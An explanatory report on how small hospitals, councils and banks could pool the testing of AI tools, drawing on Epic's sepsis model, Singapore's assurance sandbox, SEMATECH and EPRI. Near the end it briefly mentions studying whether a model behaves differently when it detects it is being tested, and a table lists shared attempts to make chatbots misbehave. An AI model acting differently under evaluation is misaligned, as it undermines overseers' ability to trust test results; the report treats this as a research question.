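In 2018, Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a cut-off. Epic summarised the model's accuracy using AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a model that guesses has 0.5.

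Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, from tests at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering more than 920,000 patients and found a lower average of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Across nine hospitals in a single network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. In one study at the University of Michigan, it caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

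Patel and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned patterns specific to the few hospitals whose records Epic used to build it, that patients elsewhere may differ, or that medical practice may have changed since. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards is usually too late to be a useful warning.

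Epic's model for general deterioration averaged 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 Epic reported, but its models for readmission and end-of-life care did worse than Epic had reported. A hospital that had only the vendor's documents could not have known which figures to trust. With one good outside test, a consortium could have warned every member about the sepsis model, but no member could have predicted from that test whether its own result would be nearer 0.54 or 0.72.

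### What a consortium can do once

The protocol is the most useful thing to share. It defines who counts as a case, when an alert is early enough and how to combine the results. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a common protocol to test the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits. Four large health systems each analysed their own records and shared only the results, so no patient's data left the hospital. A consortium could avoid most of the privacy problems of a central database by copying this design.

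Without a common protocol, the results would be hard to compare, because they depend on the method of counting. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 25% of the patients the model flagged went on to develop sepsis during their visit. But the model recalculates its score every fifteen minutes, and only 4% of the individual scores above the same cut-off came within four hours before sepsis began. Both figures are correct, yet if one hospital reported the first and its neighbour reported the second, the same model would seem about six times better at the first hospital.

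For tools that write text, members can share test cases. The scripted consultations that exposed the missing allergies would work at any hospital with the same note-taking tool. Councils could also share test questions for their chatbots. One set of correct answers would do for questions about national benefit rules, but each council would have to supply its own answers about refuse collection.

Members can also share the work of questioning vendors. The Health AI Partnership, a group of health-care organisations led from Duke University, has published a list of what vendors should disclose. The list covers five areas, including performance, data handling and responsibility for maintenance. According to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026), four volunteers from three organisations helped to design it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) keeps a public registry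 of model cards, which are standard summaries of an AI product. Vendors submit these cards themselves, so a consortium would still need someone to ask for the evidence behind them.

Tracking versions takes little effort and could prevent a good deal of harm. The second version of Epic's sepsis model performed better than the first on every measure at all four health systems where they were compared. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version's release, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second. A consortium with an inventory of its members' tools could have told any members still using the first version to replace it or switch it off.

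### What each member has to find out for itself

Epic's figures for the second version held up better: it reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, a hospital could not have relied on another's cut-off. To catch 60% of patients with sepsis, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37. If a consortium had recommended 37 to everyone, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60%.

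Part of the difference came from the patients. The model was better at recognising sepsis in patients who arrived with it than in those who developed it during a long stay, and it did worst at the two hospitals that treated the most complicated cases. This is mildly encouraging for small hospitals, which send complicated cases elsewhere, but none of the four hospital systems resembled an independent hospital with twenty beds.

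The model's reliability also depends on a hospital's workflow. In the first hour of a visit, the model is unreliable until the laboratory has returned a blood count. About 10% of patients with sepsis at Emory and 30% at Michigan already met the definition by then without a blood count, so the model could not have given a reliable warning about any of them. The share might be even higher at a rural hospital with no laboratory staff at night, and the hospital could find out only by checking its own records.

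No test of the software can predict how staff will respond to it. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, point out that the same kind of sepsis alert helped patients in one setting and was ineffective in another. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a guide for health centres in New York State, therefore recommends that staff at each site first check the system's accuracy locally, then run a silent evaluation, in which the tool scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. After that, they should run a small pilot to find out whether the tool helps.

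The table divides the work for the kinds of tool that a small deployer might use.

| Tool | Shared by all members | Left to each member |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | Protocol, analysis software, comparison with the vendor's figures | Alert cut-off, timing of blood tests, whether nurses act on alerts |
| Note-taking tool | Scripted consultations, rules for marking errors | Patients' accents and languages, how carefully doctors check drafts |
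| Council chatbot | Questions about national rules, attempts to make it misbehave | Answers about local services, whether residents can reach a person |
| Bank payment model | Method for counting wrongly blocked payments | Customers' normal payments, how quickly staff release a blocked one |

Some products also differ between sites because the vendor adapts them. All four health systems had tuned the second sepsis model on their own past records before using it. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for this, according to Patel and colleagues. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need seven years of records. Tuning also gives hospitals slightly different models under one name, which makes it riskier to apply one hospital's results to another.

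### How much twenty hospitals can learn from one another

The following example estimates the size of that risk. Suppose twenty hospitals each had 20 patients with sepsis last year, and a model detects 80% of cases on average. Each hospital wants to know the model's detection rate for its own patients. In the formulas below, *p* is the average detection rate (0.8), *n* is the number of cases at each hospital (20) and *k* is the number of hospitals (20). The true rates differ between hospitals with a standard deviation *τ* of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Every margin of error is for 95% confidence.

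A hospital that relies on its own cases has this margin:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.16 / 20) ≈ 18 points

If the hospitals combine all 400 cases, the margin for their average is much smaller:

1.96 × √(*τ*² / *k* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*kn*)) = 1.96 × √(0.0025 / 20 + 0.16 / 400) ≈ 4.5 points

The term with *τ* allows for chance in which hospitals joined, and the other term for chance in which patients fell ill. The range given earlier for sixty hospitals, 78% to 82%, is much narrower because it was calculated as if the tool worked equally well at all of them.

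Now suppose another hospital is thinking of buying the model and has no data at all. Its best guess is the group's average, but its own rate may be higher or lower, so the full variation between hospitals enters the formula:

1.96 × √(*τ*² + *τ*² / *k* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*kn*)) ≈ 11 points

This hospital would know more about its own detection rate than a hospital that had tested the model on 20 patients and consulted nobody. A hospital can do better still by combining its 20 cases with the pool. Call the variance of the prediction from the pool *A*, which is everything under the last square root, or about 0.0030. Call the variance of the hospital's own result *B*, which is 0.16 / 20, or 0.0080. The best estimate is a weighted average:

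estimate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × pool average, where *w* = *A* / (*A* + *B*) ≈ 0.27

margin = 1.96 × √(*AB* / (*A* + *B*)) ≈ 9 points

For example, if the model caught 13 of 20 cases at one hospital, its measured rate there is 65%. The formula moves this most of the way towards the average, to about 76%, because 20 cases are weak evidence that the hospital is unusual. Strictly, the pool should leave out the hospital's own cases so they don't count twice, but with twenty hospitals this hardly changes the result.

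Larger differences between sites make the pool much less useful:

| Standard deviation between hospitals | Own 20 cases only | Average of the pool | Hospital with no data | Own cases plus the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | ±18 | ±4 | ±4 | ±4 |
| 5 points | ±18 | ±4.5 | ±11 | ±9 |
| 10 points | ±18 | ±6 | ±20 | ±13 |

If the standard deviation between hospitals is 10 points, a hospital learns slightly more from its own 20 patients than from the other hospitals' 400. Recruiting more hospitals would not solve this, because even with an unlimited number and a standard deviation of only 5 points, a hospital with no data of its own could not predict its rate to better than about ±10 points. Collecting more local cases would help more, since a hospital with 100 of its own could combine them with the pool and reach about ±6 points.

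The consortium may not know which row of the table applies to it. If the model worked equally well everywhere, chance alone would give the twenty measured rates a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, that figure would rise only to about 10. Twenty hospitals are too few to tell these cases apart reliably. The cut-offs for Epic's model varied so widely that one shared cut-off would probably make detection rates differ by far more than 5 points, so the middle row is realistic only if each hospital sets its own.

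By the same arithmetic, a shared pass mark could give false reassurance. Suppose the consortium approves any sepsis model that catches at least 70% of cases, and a model passes with an average of 80%. If the standard deviation between hospitals is 5 percentage points, the model's true rate is below 70% at about 2% of them. If it is 10 points, the rate is below 70% at about 16% of them, or nearly ten hospitals in a consortium of sixty. Staff at those hospitals might check patients less carefully because they trusted the approval.

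Resaro, a company that sells AI testing, grades each aspect of quality on a five-level scale instead of pass or fail, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. This gives buyers more detail, but a single grade for all sites would still hide the same ten hospitals. A consortium would do better to publish the range of results and describe each kind of site, so that members could look for hospitals like their own.

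### The Health AI Partnership's practice network

The Health AI Partnership has run the clearest trial of sharing expertise with small organisations. Leaders from Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California at Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper founded it with a grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*. From September 2024 to September 2025, its practice network helped five organisations that each wanted to adopt an AI tool. Four were federally qualified health centres, which receive federal money to treat patients with little access to care, and one was a community hospital.

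The network had a hub-and-spoke design. The hubs were the Partnership and ten experienced organisations, including health systems, a law firm and a vendor of records software. They gave the five spokes individual mentoring, office hours and a place to share experiences. The spokes' tools included note-taking systems, a sepsis model, a model that predicts missed appointments and one that screens for diabetic eye disease. The spokes had trouble interpreting vendors' data and judging whether a tool worked under real conditions, so the hubs helped them choose measures and record a baseline before introducing the tool. The network shared advice rather than test results, and the tools varied so much that there were few results to combine.

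By the end, three of the five had piloted their tools and the other two were preparing to. Duke Institute for Health Innovation also reports that surveys showed a 53% increase in the organisations' knowledge of AI. These results are evidence of progress towards adoption, but little evidence of whether the tools were accurate or safe. The five had won their places in a competition, so they were probably keener than most. Gulamali and colleagues argue that programmes like this should be judged by safe and effective use rather than adoption. An independent evaluation was under way when they wrote in October 2025, but its findings were not yet available.

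North Country HealthCare, one of the five, shows how much can go wrong before testing starts. It runs 13 small clinics in northern Arizona, and its clinicians had begun using free AI tools on their own. Jennifer Cortes, a doctor there, wanted something safer and joined the network to pilot a note-taking tool. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the clinics then had trouble with their internet connections almost daily. The supplier of their records software was ending support for their version, so they faced a year-long move to a new one. The chief information officer and compliance director both left. The organisation had already hesitated over the tool's price, and then its finances got worse.

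Advice from Mayo or Duke could make up for some of the missing staff, and Cortes was grateful for help with reviewing documents, but advice could not fix the internet connection. San Ysidro Health, a member in California, had failed once with AI before joining. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) quotes one of its vice presidents as saying, "It wasn't the vendor, it was us." A consortium should therefore check whether a new member can run a tool before it spends money on testing one there.

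The network was also tiny, with eleven organisations supporting five others in a country that has about 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals. Each hub would have to serve many more members for the model to make much difference. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each spoke have a project manager, IT and analytics staff, a clinician to champion the tool and a senior executive. Hubs or outside firms can supply some of these people, but a twenty-bed hospital would struggle to spare the rest.

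### Networks that already share services

Clinics that already share technology can more easily share testing too. OCHIN, a non-profit that provides records systems and other services, has more than 300 member organisations in 44 states, including a third of the country's federally qualified health centres. Stoll (2025), in *AI in Safety Net Facilities*, describes a shared network in which OCHIN validates AI tools locally, refines them on real data and keeps monitoring them. Stoll, an OCHIN executive, gives no prices or test results, so it is hard to say how thorough the testing is. Still, when members keep their records in one system, a single team can write the code that extracts the data for all of them.

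Iowa's 14 community health centres work together on a smaller scale through their state association. They want to pilot a tool at one centre, learn quickly and then spread what works to the others. Kari Pape Rosentrater, the association's technology director, recalls in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026) that teams at first did not know what questions to ask. The association used CHAI's guides to write playbooks that each centre could adapt.

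The association looks first at AI features from its existing records vendors, partly because a colleague of Rosentrater regards them as already tested. The history of Epic's sepsis model is a good reason to be careful about that assumption. These features are convenient and often cheaper, but the vendor's testing may not predict how they work in Iowa. A pilot at one centre also can't show how they will work at the other thirteen, so each centre should at least run a short check before relying on them.

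CHAI once had a more ambitious plan. In a 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, some of its leaders and two federal officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health-care AI for developers and hospitals. The laboratories could have given small hospitals independent results that they could not have produced themselves. However, results based mostly on records from large teaching hospitals might not have applied well to rural ones, for the reasons in the worked example.

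CHAI currently gives small clinics mostly guidance. In August 2025 it announced a partnership with the National Association of Community Health Centers to create training, research on validating AI tools, and a certification for vendors that sell to these clinics, Healthcare Dive reported. CHAI's 2026 guide for New York offers free worksheets, a risk-rating tool and frameworks for testing particular uses of AI. With these, a clinic doesn't have to invent its own method, but it still needs someone to run the tests.

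### Singapore's pilot and the banks

Singapore has gone further in arranging actual tests. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's technology regulator, began matching organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. By May it had paired 17 deployers with 16 testers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the deployers came from ten industries, including banking and health care, and that most applications were for internal use with a person checking the output. Each application had to be in use or close to it, and the tester had to be independent of its builder and its user. Testers had to examine the whole application, including the data and software around the language model.

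Ready-made test sets were of little use, except for checking whether public-facing tools produced offensive or dangerous content. No participant already had the right test data, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases for each use. This is probably the best argument in the pilot's results for a sector consortium. The pilot's seventeen applications were unrelated, so each needed a new set of cases, but sixty hospitals using the same note-taking tool could share most of one set.

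Marking the answers was another bottleneck. The most popular methods were human review and using a second language model as a judge. Human reviewers can't check enough answers, but an AI judge makes mistakes and needs experts to calibrate it. A consortium could have doctors mark a few hundred notes once, then use those marks to check the judge each time it grades a new version of the tool.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants also wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system. This suggests they could not yet rely on two testers agreeing. A consortium that commissions a test for sixty members should therefore pay a second team to repeat part of it, since any mistake would affect all of them.

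In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It had tested 30 applications by the time Singapore announced a plan to accredit testing firms in 2026, The Edge Singapore reported. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). An application must add something new to what the organisers already know, so a council with an ordinary chatbot might not qualify, though it could learn from a published test of another organisation's chatbot.

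The sandbox tests applications one at a time, and there seems to be no public example of small banks testing an AI model together. The closest is Veritas, an earlier Singaporean project in which the central bank and a group of financial companies developed a common method for checking whether AI treats customers fairly, such as when it decides who gets credit. Each bank could apply the method to its own customers' data, and the group released software for it that other banks can use.

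This division would suit the community bank with four branches. It handles thousands of ordinary payments a month, so its own records are enough to measure how often the model wrongly blocks one. But it may see only a handful of confirmed frauds in a year, so it would need other banks' cases to estimate how many the model misses. Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, so those cases would have to be recent.

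### When vendors help to pay

Shared testing needs money and technical knowledge. Vendors have both, and many existing programmes depend on them to some extent. A records software vendor was one of the hubs in the practice network. The Health AI Partnership worked with Roche, a drug and diagnostics company, to design a framework for evaluating AI products. Mark Sendak, a former leader of the Partnership, now runs Vega Health, which brings AI tools to community and rural hospitals. CHAI plans to certify vendors, and its 3,000 members include technology companies. When it proposed the assurance laboratories, some Republican members of Congress objected that big technology companies could gain influence over the approval of their competitors' products.

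None of this shows that anyone gave biased advice. But small clinics turn to these programmes because they can't evaluate AI themselves, so they would be unlikely to notice a bias. A vendor that helps write a protocol might subtly bias it by favouring measures on which its product does well, such as accuracy over a whole hospital stay instead of in the next four hours. Testing firms have a similar conflict of interest if they hope for more work from the company whose product they test. Singapore's sandbox openly offers testers a chance to meet potential customers.

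Vendors should have some part in testing, since they know how their products work and can fix them. Epic has released open-source software that hospitals can use to test models on their own data. Duke and the University of Wisconsin tried it on Epic's readmission model and concluded that hospitals with few resources could use it too. Outsiders can inspect the code for errors, which makes the vendor's conflict of interest less worrying. A consortium could accept this sort of help, and even flat fees from vendors, if its members alone chose the measures and it published every result.

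### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a product. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a different statistical method from the first and learns from local records. Years of research on the first version therefore provide little evidence about the second. Generative AI tools can change much faster, sometimes without notice, so the results of a three-month test could be out of date before anyone reads them.

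Shared test cases are a good defence against harmful updates because they take little effort to repeat. The consortium could run its scripted consultations through the note-taking tool every week and after each announced update. If the tool started leaving out more allergies, the consortium would warn members and ask them to repeat their local checks. If nothing changed, members could reasonably put those checks off until their next scheduled round. They would still need to do them then, because an update might cause problems only with an accent or a type of patient that the scripts don't cover.

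Results can also become outdated even when the software stays the same. A hospital may open a new ward, begin treating sicker patients or change when it orders blood tests. The consortium cannot see these changes unless members report them. Each approval should therefore list the version tested, the date and the conditions at the participating sites, and should expire after a fixed period.

### What testing costs

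The programmes have published very little about costs. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* mentions "hundreds of hours" for the Singapore pilot. If this means fewer than a thousand, the average was under 60 hours per application. That seems low for a serious test, and the figure may leave out much of the deployers' own time. In Singapore, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing company PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without deep expertise or large budgets.

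Duke's own projects give a better idea of the labour. Two intensive-care doctors checked 8,924 outputs from a tool that summarises patients' notes at a change of shift. At one minute each, that would take nearly 150 hours. Duke's team also tested its sepsis model at Summa Health, a hospital system in Ohio. The model worked well there, but the test took months of preparing data and fitting the tool into the hospital's routines. A Duke researcher estimates that the AI itself accounts for only about 15% of what makes an installation succeed.

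Local work like this limits how far a consortium can reduce each member's bill. Each of *n* members pays *F* / *n* for the shared work plus *L* for its own. Suppose designing a test and its cases costs $120,000, and twenty hospitals split it. If the local work takes 60 hours at $80 an hour, each hospital pays $10,800 instead of the $124,800 it would pay alone. If it takes 600 hours, each pays $54,000 instead of $168,000. The consortium saves every member $114,000 in both cases, but many small hospitals could afford only the smaller bill.

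Outside funding could cover part of the cost. Philanthropy paid for the practice network, and Gulamali and colleagues want federal and state governments to fund similar programmes. They point to the regional centres that the federal government set up in 2010 to help small medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participants had at least partly adopted the records, compared with 58% of non-participants, though practices that asked for help may already have been more eager. Federal support for two telehealth centres came to about $16 million over five years. A national programme for testing AI could easily cost more, since it would have to repeat much of its work whenever the products changed.

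Members of a consortium can also reduce their local work by sharing the code for extracting data, as OCHIN's members can. Sixty hospitals that used three records systems between them would need three versions of the code instead of sixty. Someone at each hospital would still have to check the extracted records, because hospitals with identical software may record the same blood test in different places.

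## Has jointly funded research worked in other industries?

Other industries have funded research jointly for decades, with modest gains. Organisations that use AI have so far mostly produced shared documents. Members of a pool can't share the work of testing a tool until someone has worked out how to test it, and much of that research remains to be done for note-taking tools and chatbots.

### Why organisations underspend on research alone

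Suppose the $400,000 study of chatbot errors would be worth $10,000 to each of the two hundred towns. Its total value would be $2 million, but no single town would pay $400,000 for a $10,000 benefit. Economists call the benefit to the other towns a spillover. Competitors have even less incentive to fund research alone, since a rival that learns of the finding can use it to cut prices.

If a study is worth more to each company than it costs, companies may waste money by duplicating it. Fourteen large companies that each expected to gain $500,000 from the same $400,000 study might all commission it, and would together spend $5.6 million on the same findings.

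A consortium can help in both cases, but it raises spending in the first and lowers it in the second, so a change in members' research budgets can't show by itself whether the consortium was a good idea. How members set their contributions also matters. In the standard models that Flamm and Wang summarise in *SEMATECH Revisited*, a joint venture yields the largest amount of useful research when members commit to contributions together, and the smallest when each decides separately what to give.

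### SEMATECH and the chipmakers

Fourteen US chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors formed SEMATECH in 1987, three years after Congress loosened antitrust law for registered research ventures. The Defense Department paid nearly half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Member companies lent about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated how SEMATECH membership affected companies' research spending. They compared 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of the fourteen members, and controlled for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years in the industry. Membership seemed to reduce a company's total research spending, dues included, by about 1.4% of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year for all the members in the sample combined. Irwin and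 Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mainly spared its members from duplicating one another's work.

Their model also gives a sense of how well joint research suited each member. Let *θ* be the amount of its own research that a member could drop for each dollar SEMATECH spent. If fourteen equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches them, then:

cut in total research spending = (2 × 14 × *θ* × 1% of sales) − 1% of sales

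Setting the cut at 1.4% of sales gives a *θ* of about 0.09, meaning that a dollar of SEMATECH's spending replaced only about nine cents of research at any one member. Joining still paid, because each dollar of dues came with $27 from the other members and the government, and saved the member about $2.40 of its own research spending. Without the government's money, each dollar of dues would have saved about $1.20. Joint research can therefore be worth funding even when it fits each member's needs poorly, provided enough others contribute.

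These figures are uncertain. When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data, they found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for two measures of research spending. One estimate, published as a fall of about one percentage point, should have been close to zero. Estimates that gave larger companies more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the results remained imprecise and changed with the method. Flamm and Wang thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat", but said this did not prove anything about duplication.

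Better evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members paid more after the subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. But some of the dissatisfied companies had left by then.

Smaller chipmakers had complained from early on. The dues were 1% of semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work at SEMATECH's laboratory in Texas for a year or more. If they had joined, they might have had little influence over what SEMATECH studied.

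Three members had left SEMATECH by early 1993. They objected that it had shifted from developing chipmaking methods to funding the companies that built chipmaking equipment. Projects with those companies had grown from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years.

Unlike the chipmakers, small AI deployers do almost no research, so they have little to save by cutting it. Their gain would look more like another case that Flamm and Wang describe, in which companies split the cost of some preliminary work and can then afford projects of their own that had been too expensive. If a consortium worked out a reliable way to check AI-drafted notes, small hospitals that now check nothing might start, and the increase in their spending would be a sign of success.

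### Which Japanese consortia produced more

SEMATECH is a single case, so it can't show which features of a consortium matter. Japan's government sponsored many consortia between 1980 and 1992, and Branstetter and Sakakibara had usable data on about 145 of them for *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* They counted the patents that companies took out in each consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared participants with similar companies that stayed out.

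Simple comparisons suggested a large increase in patents, but the strictest one, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, put the increase at around 5%. Because many companies belonged to several consortia, Branstetter and Sakakibara could also compare how the same company did in different consortia.

Research consortia did better when their members worked on similar technology. The study scored each pair of companies from 0 to 1 by how similarly their patents were spread across technical fields. In one set of results, consortia whose members scored one standard deviation higher (about 0.2) produced roughly 14% more US patents. Consortia that did basic research also outperformed those working on applications. Consortia seemed to do worse when their members competed in product markets, though that result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Having a centralised organisation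 made no clear difference.

The size of the budget also made little difference, which Branstetter and Sakakibara took as a sign that design matters more than money. That may overstate the importance of design. They had to assume that each consortium's budget was divided equally between members and years, and errors in that assumption can hide a real effect of budget.

Companies also appear to have held back some inventions. Under many of the consortia's rules, the consortium owned patents from the joint work. Members' patenting levelled off as projects neared their end and then jumped, probably because companies waited until they could own the patents themselves. A hospital would have less to gain from withholding a finding that a vendor's tool omits allergies, since it can't patent that finding.

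These results favour a narrow consortium of sixty hospitals with the same kinds of tool over a broad alliance of everyone who uses AI. They also favour basic research, but that is harder to follow because members with small budgets want answers quickly. So did the chipmakers: SEMATECH put about 80% of its research money into projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. The Japanese evidence is a weak guide for deployers, though, because patents measure invention and a deployer mostly needs to know whether a tool works.

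### How electric utilities pay for research

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for utilities, is a closer model. Like town councils and many rural hospitals, most of its members serve different areas and compete little.

Each June, EPRI publishes a list of research programmes by subject, and member utilities choose which to fund for the following year. EPRI's *Information, Communication and Cyber Security (ICCS) Quick Reference Guide* explains that fees in that area depend on the utility's size, measured by the peak load on its transmission lines in the previous year. Of every $100,000 in membership fees, $12,000 goes to riskier research that may take more than five or ten years to produce benefits. Another $25,000 can go into an account for extra projects of the member's choice. Funders receive the results of their programmes at no further charge,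 and everyone else has to buy them.

In its 2025 price list for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a smaller member, EPRI required a three-year commitment and at least $250,000 for research outside nuclear power. Most programmes on power generation, including one on cybersecurity, cost $36,810 each, so the minimum would buy almost seven. The cooperative could also buy parts of some programmes. All the research on overhead lines cost $162,822, but the project on line switches alone cost $8,304.

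A twenty-bed hospital or a small town could not afford a quarter of a million dollars. But East Kentucky is owned by local electric cooperatives, so these small utilities share one membership. If sixty hospitals joined a similar body as one member at that price, each would pay about $4,200.

EPRI's staff choose projects with advice from the members who pay for them. Each programme in the guide has an advisory group of its funders, which meets twice a year, and specialist task forces open only to utilities that fund at least one relevant project. A small utility can get a task-force seat cheaply by funding a single project, but it has no say in a programme it can't afford. Vendors may attend task-force meetings only by specific invitation, and only for the part in which they present. An AI consortium worried about vendors' influence could easily adopt the same rule.

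There seems to be no estimate of EPRI's effect comparable to the work on SEMATECH. In a statement for Kentucky's utility regulator, East Kentucky Power Cooperative lists regular meetings on boiler reliability among the benefits of one EPRI programme. Several executives from SEMATECH's member companies similarly told government auditors that its technology spread most easily through direct contact between people. A consortium that only emailed reports to its members would lose the benefits of that contact.

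### What deployers write and study together today

The largest joint effort by AI deployers is the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US public agencies. It began after vendors were reluctant to answer the city of San José's questions about privacy and data use (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*). About fifty agencies met in November 2023, and within four months they had written seven model documents. Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that the coalition had more than 3,000 individual members from over 900 agencies by April 2026.

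The GovAI Coalition's main products are documents that an agency can copy and adapt, including an AI policy, a contract addendum for vendors, a plan for responding to AI incidents, and the AI FactSheet, a standard form on which vendors describe their systems. GovAI Coalition (2025) also lists a registry of more than fifty completed FactSheets and a collection of contracts that other agencies can use. A council with one IT employee could adopt the incident plan in an afternoon, and might otherwise never have a plan.

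Banks have an equivalent, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial companies, developed it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI framework. It contains 230 control objectives, statements of what a company should have in place, and fewer of them apply to companies that have only begun to use AI. A community bank can use the framework to check that someone is responsible for monitoring its payment model, but not to find out how often the model blocks a family's rent payment.

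Unlike a shared template, research can produce results that surprise the people who did it. Templates are useful because they save each member from drafting the same documents, but a FactSheet contains only what the vendor chose to disclose, and an incident plan doesn't help members find out which incidents are likely.

Nine agencies have given the coalition 26,900 pairs of translated terms in fifteen languages, which a consortium could use to measure how often translation tools get government vocabulary wrong. Paying for such research would be harder. The coalition has relied on volunteers. San José's council approved its conversion into an independent non-profit in April 2026, and San José Spotlight reports that a $150,000 grant would support the change. The whole grant would cover less than half the cost of the hypothetical chatbot study. San José hopes that independence will attract donors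 who were unwilling to fund a government project.

EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium, launched in March 2025, is closer to research. EPRI says the consortium's aims include collecting industry data for training and testing AI, building models for the power sector, and running a "sandbox" where members can evaluate possible uses under controlled conditions. According to the American Public Power Association, EPRI had already developed a first set of models with NVIDIA and the AI company Articul8.

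Most of this is about building and using AI, and comparatively little is about how it fails. One reason may be the membership, which includes more than 120 utilities and energy companies and more than 130 technology providers, according to a press release from Bolo AI (2026), a vendor that joined in June. Vendors have good reason to want new uses for AI, and less reason to pay for a study of its mistakes.

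### Questions that deployers are well placed to answer

Deployers should study what happens after installation, because they have information that developers don't. A developer may have the log of a consultation, but the hospital knows what the patient is allergic to, what the doctor changed before signing, and whether anyone came to harm. If sixty hospitals added those facts to an audit comparing notes with recordings, they could find out which errors reach patients.

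Staff over-reliance is another good subject for joint research. In the MedStar simulation, 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted message. A consortium could test whether highlighting medicines and allergies in a draft helps them catch errors. It could give doctors drafts about invented patients, each with one planted error, and randomly choose who sees the highlighting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60% in the share who miss the error, it would need about 150 doctors in each group. No twenty-bed hospital employs 300 doctors, but sixty hospitals could supply five each. The experiment doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the result could be useful for other note-taking tools.

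Consortia could also look for faster ways to monitor a tool than checking notes against recordings. Software can easily measure how much of each draft a doctor rewrites. If doctors rewrite more when the tool gets worse, a hospital could audit notes only when that number rises. But doctors who trust the tool too much may rewrite very little however bad it gets. Members could test whether rewriting is a reliable signal by collecting both measures for the same few thousand notes.

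Other questions require access to the model itself, a lot of computing power and people who know how to train models. A consortium could establish that a tool drops allergies mentioned late in a long conversation, but it would need these resources to find out why, and whether different training would prevent it. The same is true of research into whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. University researchers can do part of this work on models that developers publish in full, and a consortium could help pay for it. For a vendor's private model, members would have to send their evidence to the developer and press for an answer.

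## Why would a member contribute when it can simply listen?

A consortium can only study the failures it hears about, and a member can read every alert without ever filing a report. Economists call this free-riding. The limited evidence suggests that a consortium would do better to make reporting easy and safe than to expel members who don't report.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to pursue it. Each would bear the full burden of acting but get only a fraction of the benefit, and would get that fraction anyway if somebody else acted. Small groups can sometimes escape the problem. Larger ones have to compel their members to contribute or offer "selective incentives", Olson's term for benefits that only contributors receive. A medical association, for example, may lobby for all doctors but reserve its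 journal and insurance for members.

Inactive members were a problem for most of the European information-sharing centres and for the COVID-19 coalition. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that a company gets no reward for sharing, while its competitors can use the information without sharing any of their own.

### Two models of security sharing

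*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each spend money to prevent breaches. Alone, a company spends until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. If the two share what they learn, part of each company's spending also protects the other, so each spends less. Each can then reach its old level of security for less money, but its actual security may rise or fall, depending on how well the other's spending can replace its own.

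Both companies gain from sharing their findings, but each would gain more by using its partner's and withholding its own. If both do this, they invest too little. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing needs some added incentive to deliver its benefits.

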